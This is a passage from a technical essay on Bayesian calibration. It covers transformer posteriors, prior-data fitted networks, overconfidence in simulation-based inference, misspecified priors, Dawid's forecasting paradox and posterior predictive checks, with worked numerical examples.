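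Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, study the question with a method that recovers the posterior, not just the next prediction. (A Bayes-filtered transformer is trained on sequences from tasks drawn from a prior, as here.) They give the network some data, let it generate a long continuation one item at a time, and estimate θ from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads. Repeating this many times gives a sample from the posterior implied by the network's predictions, and starting with no data gives a sample from its prior.

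The method works because, in an infinite exchangeable sequence (one in which the order of outcomes does not affect their joint probability), θ is the long-run frequency. For a transformer trained on coins from the uniform generator, the method recovered a nearly uniform prior and, after 5 heads in 32 flips, a posterior close to the exact one, whose density is proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷.

Aswadi and colleagues then trained transformers on urn draws, linear regression and Markov chains, varying the number of training tasks, M. With eight urns or eight regression tasks, the recovered prior matched the training tasks. In all three settings, as M increased, the posterior moved away from the one for the M training tasks and towards the one for the wide family. This more direct measurement confirms the earlier finding.

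Which posterior the network approximates also depends on how long it trains. With 32 tasks in the urn and regression settings, and eight in the Markov chain setting, the network first approached the posterior for the wide family and later moved towards the one for its training tasks. Longer training brought it closer to the theoretical optimum but made it worse at new tasks.

Aswadi and colleagues gave data from a new task to the network trained on eight regression tasks, and its posterior matched neither candidate. Either the network does something else on unfamiliar data, or its predictions there are not exchangeable, in which case the recovered distribution need not be a posterior. They do not know which explanation is right, and the conditions that would settle the question are hard to check for a trained network.

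### Networks that take a whole data set as input

Prior-data fitted networks, some of which are in practical use, are transformers trained on data sets simulated from a chosen prior. They then make predictions for a real data set without further training. The best known is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. These networks are trained with log loss, so their target is the posterior predictive distribution under the chosen prior. They usually divide a continuous outcome into bins, in which case the optimum is a binned version of that distribution.

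Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, ask whether a transformer can represent this optimum at all. They consider Gaussian process regression with n observations and noise variance σ². The matrix G contains the prior covariances between the function's values at the n inputs, k contains their covariances with the value at a new input, and y contains the observed outcomes. The exact predictive is normal with mean

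kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹y,

and its variance requires the same calculation with k in place of y. A network must therefore solve two systems of n linear equations, and Kang and colleagues construct a transformer in which every layer performs one step of an iterative solution to both.

For the single equation au = b, the iteration starts at u = 0, and each layer replaces u with u + η(b − au), where η is a fixed step size. This multiplies the error by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.015 and a = 100, the factor is −0.5, so the error halves at every layer. With a = 200, the factor is −2, and after 32 layers the error is about four billion times as large as at the start.

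In the full problem, the largest eigenvalue of G takes the place of a and grows in proportion to n. A network whose step size works for 100 observations can therefore fail completely with many more. Kang and colleagues trained networks on 64 to 128 observations and tested them on 40 to 200, and the errors rose sharply outside the training range.

The remedy is to divide the attention weights by their sum at each step, as most transformers do. The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled system then stays between 1 and 1 + σ² for any n, so one step size works throughout. Networks with this normalization remained accurate from 40 to 200 observations.

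Normalization prevents the iteration from diverging, but convergence still depends on n. For the smooth functions that Kang and colleagues study, more observations make the system harder to solve, and in their construction the number of layers that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to n. In tests with up to 1,024 observations, deeper networks and wider training ranges reduced the error, but the error of any one network still increased with n, even though the exact posterior gets more precise with more data.

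For Gaussian processes with known settings, the constructed transformer can come as close to the exact predictive as we like, given enough layers and bins, except for outcomes outside the range of the bins. Transformers therefore have enough capacity for this task, but the construction does not show that training finds these weights, as the authors acknowledge. Their trained networks improved with depth, bins and normalization as expected from the construction, but those networks also kept part of its structure.

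Networks used in practice may behave differently. Kang and colleagues note that the second version of TabPFN, trained on data sets of up to 2,048 rows, still has competitive predictive performance at 10,000 rows. But a network can predict well even if its forecasts are some way from the exact posterior. In a direct comparison on house prices in Sacramento, a prior-data fitted network closely followed a conventional Gaussian process except in areas without nearby observations, where users most need a good estimate of uncertainty.

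### Why trained posteriors are often too narrow

Neural posterior estimation trains a network to predict θ from y, returning a density q(θ | y). Scientists use it with simulators that may take hours per run, so they can't generate fresh data at every training step. With continuous data, each simulated y usually occurs only once, paired with a single θ. A flexible network could lower its training loss without limit by placing an ever narrower spike at that θ. Scientists can stop training before this happens, but reusing the same simulations still tends to make posteriors too narrow.

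Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, showed how common the problem is by testing seven methods on seven benchmarks, including a queue, an epidemic and the merger of two black holes, using 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one network for all data sets, they measured coverage on at least 5,000 new pairs of θ and y. They averaged coverage over the prior, so any shortfall too large to be chance is approximation error.

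Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was more likely with few simulations but still possible with many, as *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) also warns. The worst results often came from sequential methods, which concentrate their simulations on values of θ that look plausible for one observed data set. Hermans and colleagues suggest that errors in these methods can reinforce themselves, because if an early estimate wrongly gives a region very low probability, the method runs few simulations there and the error is unlikely to be corrected.

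Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though not always enough. The networks make different errors, so the averaged posterior is wider than a typical network's posterior. Training each network on a random resample of the simulations was less reliable, perhaps because each resample contains fewer distinct simulations.

The next response was to change the training loss. Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation*, worked with networks that distinguish matching pairs of θ and y from mismatched ones, like those in the f_NL study. If d(θ, y) is the probability that a pair matches, they require

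(average of d over matching pairs) + (average of d over mismatched pairs) = 1.

The exact classifier is d = p(θ, y)/[p(θ, y) + p(θ)p(y)]. Its averages over p(θ, y) and p(θ)p(y) add up to the integral of [p(θ, y) + p(θ)p(y)]d, which equals the integral of p(θ, y), or 1. The exact classifier therefore meets the condition, and a penalty for violating it does not change the optimum.

The penalty matters when a network falls short of the optimum. Delaunoy and colleagues prove that if a classifier meets the condition, the ratio of the exact probability to its own probability averages at least 1 over matching pairs. It therefore tends to be less confident than the exact classifier, although this need not hold for any particular data set. A classifier that always outputs 1/2 also meets the condition, and its posterior is the prior. When the researchers made the penalty very large with only 1,024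 simulations, their networks collapsed to this solution.

With a moderate penalty, the balanced networks had at least the stated coverage for every problem and number of simulations tested. When simulations were few, they gave the true θ a somewhat lower density than ordinary networks did, but the difference disappeared with more simulations. *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors* (Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to neural posterior estimation. Most of the balanced posteriors were again wide enough, but those for Two Moons, a problem with crescent-shaped posteriors, were consistently overconfident.

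Newer tests are less favourable to balancing. In *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026), Laplante, Hikida and colleagues compared balancing with ordinary training and with their own method. Their method minimizes the worst loss over all distributions close to the simulated data, instead of the loss on those data alone. In practice, it penalizes sharp changes in the log density near the training pairs, which discourages narrow spikes.

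| Problem | Ordinary training | Balanced training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problem with five unknowns | Overconfident | Too wide | Too wide |
| Predator and prey populations | Overconfident | Overconfident with few simulations | Slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations |
| Two Moons | About right on average | Too wide | About right |
| Inverse kinematics | About right on average, but variable | Overconfident with few simulations, too wide with many | About right |
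| Cosmology, 900 simulations | Severely overconfident | Strongly overconfident | Closest to the stated coverage |

The cosmology result should worry people who use these methods, because 900 simulations is a realistic number when each one takes a lot of computation. With only 100 test cases, though, chance alone gives observed coverage a standard deviation of up to 5 percentage points. Laplante and colleagues also trained every method without early stopping, a common safeguard against memorization, so their main comparison may exaggerate the overconfidence a careful user would get.

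Coverage alone would be a poor way to choose between these methods, since a network can improve it by moving towards the prior. Laplante and colleagues therefore also report log loss on new pairs, and robust training had the lowest loss overall. Most of its computing time goes into choosing the strength of the penalty. On the predator and prey problem, one training run took 93 seconds, but the full search took 25 minutes. A theoretical bound could supply the strength without a search, but the authors find its value far too conservative to be useful.

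Overconfidence in networks trained on few simulations is therefore still a problem in 2026, and users have to test their own networks. A network that handles any data set can be tested for coverage on new simulations without retraining, but running them may take too long when each one takes hours.

### What about language models?

A language model's initial training also minimizes log loss, on the next word or part of a word. If the theorem applies, the optimum is the true probability of each continuation in the process that produced the text. But nobody can write down that process or say exactly what θ would be. Without a generative model, we can't compute the exact forecast, measure excess log loss, or simulate new cases with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues make the same point when they explain why they used artificial tasks.

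They suggest looking in large language models for the internal structures they found in their small transformers. Finding such structures would not show that the model's probabilities are right. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method for recovering a network's prior and posterior works on language models.

Later training also changes the target. Developers often train a language model further to produce answers that earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Fan shows that the optimum is then proportional to

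(original probability) × exp(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives two possible answers probabilities of 75 and 25 percent, which happen to be exact, and the reward for the first is higher by β. The new optimum gives the first answer 89 percent. Perfect training on this objective would make the model overconfident.

We can still describe the uniform coin generator in a prompt, list some flips, and compare the model's forecast with Laplace's rule. This tests whether the model can follow a stated generative model. If the prompt lists only the flips, the result is much harder to interpret. A forecast of 0.51 after two heads would be badly wrong for the uniform generator but exactly right for the earlier prior concentrated on nearly fair coins, which probably better describes the coins people write about.

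## What is left of the guarantee when the generative model is only believed?

The calibration proof still works, but it now shows that someone who believes the generative model must expect calibrated posteriors, whether or not the model is true. The actual frequencies can be quite different from the posterior probabilities, depending on which part of the model is wrong and how much data there is about each unknown.

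### A wrong prior or a wrong noise level

In the normal example, the analyst assumes that θ and the measurement error e both have standard deviation 1, and reports the 90 percent interval y/2 ± 1.163. Suppose their real standard deviations are τ and s. The interval still contains θ when e − θ lies within 2.326 of zero, but e − θ now has variance τ² + s² instead of 2. Averaged over θ and y, the coverage is

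2Φ(2.326/√(τ² + s²)) − 1.

If θ has standard deviation 2, the formula gives the 70 percent found earlier. If θ has standard deviation 0.5, the intervals contain it 96 percent of the time. The formula is symmetric in τ and s, so noise with a standard deviation of 2 also gives 70 percent.

In the two 70 percent cases, the analyst errs in opposite directions. After a measurement of 3, the analyst reports N(1.5, 0.5). If θ really has standard deviation 2, large values of θ are more common than the analyst assumes, and the exact posterior is N(2.4, 0.8). If instead the noise has standard deviation 2, the measurement should get less weight, and the exact posterior is N(0.6, 0.8).

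More measurements of the same θ cure a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. With n measurements, the coverage is

2Φ(1.645 √((n + 1)/(τ² + ns²))) − 1.

| Real standard deviation (assumed: 1) | 1 measurement | 10 measurements | 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ: 2 | 70% | 86% | 89% |
| θ: 0.5 | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Noise: 2 | 70% | 61% | 59% |
| Noise: 0.5 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

If the noise has standard deviation 2, the standard error of the average measurement is twice what the analyst thinks, however many measurements there are.

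Two mistakes can also cancel. If θ has variance 1.5 and the noise has variance 0.5, then e − θ has variance 2, as the analyst assumed, and the analyst's intervals have exactly their stated coverage at every level. But the exact posterior is N(0.75y, 0.375), so the analyst's N(y/2, 1/2) is wrong for every y.

SBC, run in the usual way, cannot detect any of these errors. The simulated data and the program's posterior both use the assumed prior and noise level, so the ranks are uniform whatever the real θ and the real noise are like. Dax and colleagues list this as a limitation of calibration tests, which work only on simulated observations with parameters drawn from the assumed prior. An analyst could measure the effect of a particular mistake by simulating θ with standard deviation 2 and leaving the inference program unchanged. The histogram would then be U-shaped, with 21 percent of the ranks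 in each outer tenth, but this would not show whether the analyst has actually made that mistake.

### Where the proof breaks

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Sung and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of credible regions as valid if, for every α, the true θ falls outside the region of level 1 − α in at most a fraction α of runs. If the regions are valid, then a claim that holds only for values of θ outside the 90 percent region is true in at most 10 percent of runs, even if the analyst chose the claim after seeing the data.

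In the calibration proof, the inner average over θ within each data set uses the analyst's posterior. This is valid only if θ came from the analyst's prior. If θ came from another prior, the correct inner average gives each θ an extra weight, equal to the correct posterior density divided by the analyst's. For a fixed y and a correct data model, this weight is proportional to the true prior density divided by the analyst's. If θ has standard deviation 2 but the analyst assumes 1, values near 3 are about 15 times as common as the analyst believes, and values near 0 are half as common. The analyst's intervals rarely reach a θ of 3, so coverage falls.

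Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters in factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain correlations between test items by a hidden trait. In their model, each item is a multiple of the trait plus independent noise, and an item's communality is the share of its variance that comes from the trait. They simulated 100 people answering 5 or 15 items and generated 512 data sets for each condition. They used a prior recommended by other researchers, nearly flat for the multiples and inverse-gamma for the variances. Each region covered all the unknowns jointly (10 for 5 items, 30 for 15). The regions were ellipses around the posterior mode or highest-density regions, which contain the values with the highest posterior density.

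| Items and type of region | Communalities random, 0.2 to 0.8 | All communalities 0.3 | All communalities 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, ellipse | Too low | Too low (worst case for ellipses) | Adequate |
| 5, highest density | Too low (worst case for this type) | Too low | Too low |
| 15, ellipse | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| 15, highest density | Adequate | Adequate | Too low |

The column with random communalities is the clearest evidence against the prior, because using the generating distribution as the prior would have produced calibrated regions there. In the other two columns the true parameters are fixed, so a shortfall could also occur because calibration on average over the prior does not imply coverage at fixed parameter values. The experiment shows that a recommended prior and 100 respondents are not enough to guarantee coverage.

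### The price of coverage at every parameter value

Liu and colleagues recommend that analysts who pick priors for convenience adjust their credible regions to have at least the stated coverage at every θ. Such regions also have at least the stated coverage under any prior, as shown earlier. The method keeps the shape of each region but changes the level stated for it.

In the normal example, the 90 percent interval after a measurement of 1 runs from −0.66 to 1.66. If we set θ to one end of the interval and simulate new measurements, the posterior mean is at least 1.163 away from θ in 5 percent of simulations for the lower end and 25 percent for the upper end. The method uses the larger figure, so the interval becomes a 75 percent interval. To get a 90 percent interval, the analyst has to widen it to run from −1.28 to 2.28.

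By our calculation, the adjusted 90 percent interval for any positive y runs from −1.28 to y + 1.28. It always contains θ if θ is between −1.28 and 1.28, and contains it 90 percent of the time otherwise. When the assumed model is right, its average width is 3.69, compared with 3.29 for the standard confidence interval, which needs no prior. The adjusted interval is wider than necessary because the adjustment moves both ends outward together when only one is a problem. The FreB method described earlier sets a separate cut-off for every θ, and its intervals have an average width of 2.81.

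The factor analysis results were similar. The adjusted regions had at least their stated coverage in every condition, but they were too conservative, especially with 5 items and low communalities. With 15 items, the adjusted highest-density regions had close to exact coverage. The method is more useful in factor analysis than in the normal example because factor analysis has no simple exact confidence region.

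The adjustment also takes a lot of computation. To find the worst point on a region's boundary, the algorithm takes 50,000 small random steps, and each step simulates new data and searches for a posterior mode twice. Liu and colleagues suggest plotting the adjustment at a grid of levels. Their example has 19 levels, which takes 1.9 million mode searches for one data set and one type of region. The algorithm may also stop at a local maximum, and the adjusted region could then still be too small.

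The approach assumes a correct data model. If the noise in the normal example has standard deviation 2, even the standard confidence interval contains θ only 59 percent of the time, whatever the value of θ. Liu and colleagues reply that analysts can test a data model by its fit to the data but rarely have a reliable way to test a prior.

### A forecaster who has only beliefs

A weather forecaster may have no explicit model, only opinions about what tends to follow what. Dawid asks what such a forecaster should expect of their own record. The forecaster is coherent, meaning their opinions form a single probability distribution over all future weather. Each day they see the outcome and then state a probability for the next day.

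Let qᵢ be the stated probability of rain on day i, and let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if not. A critic picks test days by any rule that uses only information available the day before. The rule could select every day, the days after a wet day, or the days with a forecast near 30 percent. Dawid's theorem is that if the critic picks infinitely many days, the forecaster gives probability one to

(share of test days with rain) − (average forecast on test days) → 0.

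The proof works with the forecast errors. Let dⱼ be Y − q on the j-th test day. By the forecaster's own lights, each error has mean zero given everything known the day before, so the running total

d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3 + …

is a martingale. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total never exceeds (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability one. Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sums, then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

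This is the guarantee for known models with beliefs in place of frequencies. Every mean and probability in the proof comes from the forecaster's own distribution, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will be calibrated against the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but will probably be proved wrong within days.

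### Can a coherent forecaster admit to being miscalibrated?

Dawid illustrates the difficulty with an example from John Pratt. Each day a forecaster states their median for the next day's maximum temperature. Whatever has happened so far, they give probability 1/2 to the maximum being above that median. The forecaster therefore considers these daily events independent, like flips of a fair coin, even though temperatures are strongly related from day to day.

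Suppose that 80 of the first 100 days turn out warmer than the stated medians. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the chance of at least that many was less than one in a billion. A reasonable observer would conclude that the medians are too low. But the forecaster has already used this record to set the next median, perhaps raising it a great deal. They must still give probability 1/2 to the next day being warmer than the new median, so however much they learn about the weather, they can never think that their current forecasts are biased.

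Dawid finds this hard to accept. He favours a version of what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probability zero for events we can safely ignore, such as a dart hitting one exact point. Bad calibration is too common to ignore, yet every coherent sequential forecaster gives probability zero to being badly calibrated in the long run. Adding some doubt to the prior doesn't help, because a forecaster who mixes their first opinion with several alternatives has adopted another coherent distribution, and the theorem applies to that one too.

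If it has rained on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, the forecaster could recalibrate by saying 20 percent the next time they are inclined to say 30. Dawid objects that 30 percent is already their probability given the whole record, including the outcomes of the earlier 30 percent forecasts. Replacing it with 20 percent would give one event two different probabilities on the same information.

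Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, prove a related result that does not depend on the order of events. Suppose a rule f replaces every stated probability p with f(p), whatever the event. If there are n equally likely cases, each has probability f(1/n) after recalibration, and the total must be 1, so f(1/n) = 1/n. Any k of those cases together still have probability k/n, for every n and k, so the rule leaves every fraction unchanged. A rule that raised 20 percent to 30 percent, for example, would give five equally likely outcomes a total of 150 percent.

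Their result still allows corrections that depend on the event. Someone who over-predicts rain can lower the chance of rain from 80 to 70 percent and raise the chance of a dry day from 20 to 30 percent. The result also assumes that the original probabilities were coherent, which people's probabilities often are not. Recalibration may help when they are incoherent, but Kadane and Fischhoff warn that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A correction based on hard questions could make answers to easy ones worse. They would rather improve the original forecasts by giving forecasters prompt feedback.

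Dawid responds to the paradox by recommending that people treat their own probabilities as provisional, as they would the output of a computer system for medical diagnosis. When such a system is clearly miscalibrated, its users modify or discard it, and nobody sees a paradox because nobody thought it infallible. Dawid admits that treating one's own probabilities this way is incoherent and may not improve the forecasts.

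Kadane accepts the theorem but doesn't think it is cause for alarm. He argues that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one, and that nobody could state how they would respond to every possible future discovery. I find his second point more persuasive, since 80 misses in 100 are damning even though the record is finite. If the numbers a person states only approximate what their full beliefs would imply, a bad record may show that they approximated badly, and they can correct the approximation without being incoherent.

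### Forecasts without feedback

The paradox depends on the forecaster seeing earlier outcomes. Suppose a forecaster must predict all 100 flips of one coin before the first flip, and has a uniform prior for its chance of heads. Each forecast is 1/2. But the forecaster considers every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely, so they give only a 21 percent chance to a total between 40 and 60. They are coherent but expect their forecasts to look badly calibrated on this coin. If they were certain that the coin was fair, they would treat the flips as independent and that chance would be 96 percent.

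Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events if and only if the forecaster regards the events as independent. With feedback, the forecaster always expects to be calibrated.

This partly supports J. M. Harrison's earlier argument, in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977), that people who doubt their own calibration will never see two events as independent. An error in someone's guess at the height of the Eiffel Tower suggests an error in their guess at the freezing point of mercury, a seemingly unrelated quantity, because the same person made both guesses. Dawid replies that someone who forecasts day by day with feedback cannot coherently have such doubts.

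Many psychological studies of overconfidence use batches of general-knowledge questions. A coherent person who answers such a batch without feedback need not expect to be well calibrated, so poor calibration does not prove incoherence. Kadane and Lichtenstein still suspect that the widespread findings of overconfidence are sound.

### No prior is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid saw one possible way to avoid the paradox, a coherent distribution whose forecasts would be calibrated whatever happened, but he doubted that one existed. David Oakes showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that none does.

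In Oakes's argument, the probability of rain depends on the forecast. Whenever the forecaster states a probability x, it rains with a different probability f(x), which is x + 1/2 for forecasts up to 1/2 and 1 − x for higher forecasts. On days with a forecast of 30 percent, the outcomes are then independent with an 80 percent chance of rain, so the long-run frequency of rain on those days is 80 percent. Since f(x) never equals x, the forecaster is miscalibrated at every forecast they use infinitely often. The construction works against any prior, because the probability of rain depends only on the forecast.

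The randomised forecasters described earlier can avoid this problem, but they are not Bayesian, and *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that the added randomness makes their predictions less accurate.

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, argues that failure is the normal case, not a peculiarity of contrived examples like Oakes's, in which the weather depends on the forecast. The argument can be put as a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record, each adding as many days as they like. The second player makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise. Whatever the first player has done, the second can continue until the average error is at least 25 percentage points, either on the days with forecasts below 50 percent or on the remaining days. The second player does this on every turn, so the forecaster never settles into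 calibration. A theorem about such games then implies that the sequences on which a given forecaster is calibrated form a "meagre" set, which is negligible in a precise topological sense.

Belot concludes that Bayesians are certain of success at a task where failure is typical. This conclusion relies too heavily on the word "typical", which here describes topological size rather than how often nature produces a sequence. When the generative model is known, only that frequency matters. For example, suppose a forecaster always says 1/2. By Belot's result, the sequences in which half the days are wet in the long run are topologically negligible, yet flipping a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. The result does show that logic alone cannot justify a forecaster's certainty, which also depends on some fact about the world.

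### A model that contains the truth

A fairly weak condition can be enough to guarantee calibration. Suppose the data really do come from one member of a family of distributions with a fixed number of parameters, and that enough data would identify which one. Suppose also that the prior leaves no part of the family out, which Dawid calls a full prior. Then, under some mild technical conditions, the posterior closes in on the true parameter and the forecasts approach the true probabilities. The forecasts are then calibrated in the long run with probability one under the real process, not just in the forecaster's opinion, even if the prior doesn't match any population of parameters.

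This remedy works only when data about the same unknown keep arriving. In the normal example with one measurement for each new θ, an analyst who keeps the wrong prior will still have 70 percent coverage after a million cases. The analyst could instead use those cases to estimate the spread of θ. Dax and colleagues describe this approach, called empirical Bayes, for situations where little is known about the prior. If the noise variance is known to be 1 and the measurements have variance 5, θ must have variance 4. If the noise variance is also unknown, one measurement per θ isn't enough to separate the two variances.

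A wrong model can also look calibrated. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that days are independent with a constant chance of rain and puts a uniform prior on that chance, so the forecasts follow Laplace's rule. In any sequence where the share of wet days converges, the forecasts converge to the same value, so they pass a simple calibration check.

Suppose each day actually has an 80 percent chance of having the same weather as the day before. Half of all days are wet in the long run, and the forecasts approach 1/2. On days that follow a wet day, the forecasts are still close to 1/2, but it rains 80 percent of the time. Over 200 days, about 100 will follow a wet day, and roughly 80 of those will be wet, while the forecaster expected 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Dawid's theorem also covers this selection of days, so a forecaster who trusted the model would have been sure that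 the forecasts would be calibrated on them.

### Checks from outside the model

When the generative model is only believed, the evidence for it has to come from real data. A posterior predictive check draws parameter values from the posterior computed from the real data and simulates a new data set from each. Dax and colleagues describe this as one of the few tests that can detect a wrong simulator. If the real data look unusual among the simulated ones, the simulator or the inference is wrong, but the check does not show which. Passing the check does not prove that either is right.

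The result depends on which statistic the analyst compares. Suppose the forecaster who assumes independent days has a record of 100 days, with 50 wet days and 20 changes between wet and dry. Simulated records will also have about 50 wet days, because the posterior was fitted to that number, so comparing wet days is very unlikely to reveal a problem with the model. But the simulated records will have about 49 changes, with a standard deviation of 5. The 20 changes in the real record are nearly six standard deviations below that, too few to attribute to chance.

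The check is also weak when fitting the posterior to the data moves its predictions towards those data. In the normal example, the analyst compares y with simulated measurements from N(y/2, 3/2), whose mean has already moved halfway towards y. If θ has standard deviation 2, a test at the 5 percent level flags only about 3 percent of measurements. Comparing y with the prior predictive distribution, N(0, 2), flags about 22 percent.

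With many unknowns, the analyst can check the variance of all the measurements. Better still, they can measure each θ a second time and count how often the new measurement falls inside its 90 percent predictive interval, y/2 ± 2.01.

| What is really the case | 90% intervals containing θ | Variance of y (expected: 2) | 90% predictive intervals containing the second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
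| Model correct | 90% | 2 | 90% |
| θ has standard deviation 2 | 70% | 5 | 82% |
| Noise has standard deviation 2 | 70% | 5 | 62% |
| θ has variance 1.5, noise has variance 0.5 | 90% | 2 | 96% |

Either single error can be detected from the variance of y, but the variance doesn't show which error it is. The second measurement distinguishes the two and also reveals the pair of errors that cancel. A simulation-based calibration (SBC) histogram computed from data simulated under the assumed model would be flat in all four rows.

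Sometimes a better instrument later measures θ almost exactly, and the analyst can then count how many intervals contained it. The overall count would still not reveal the errors in the last row, but among the cases with a first measurement near 3, only about 75 percent of the intervals would contain θ.
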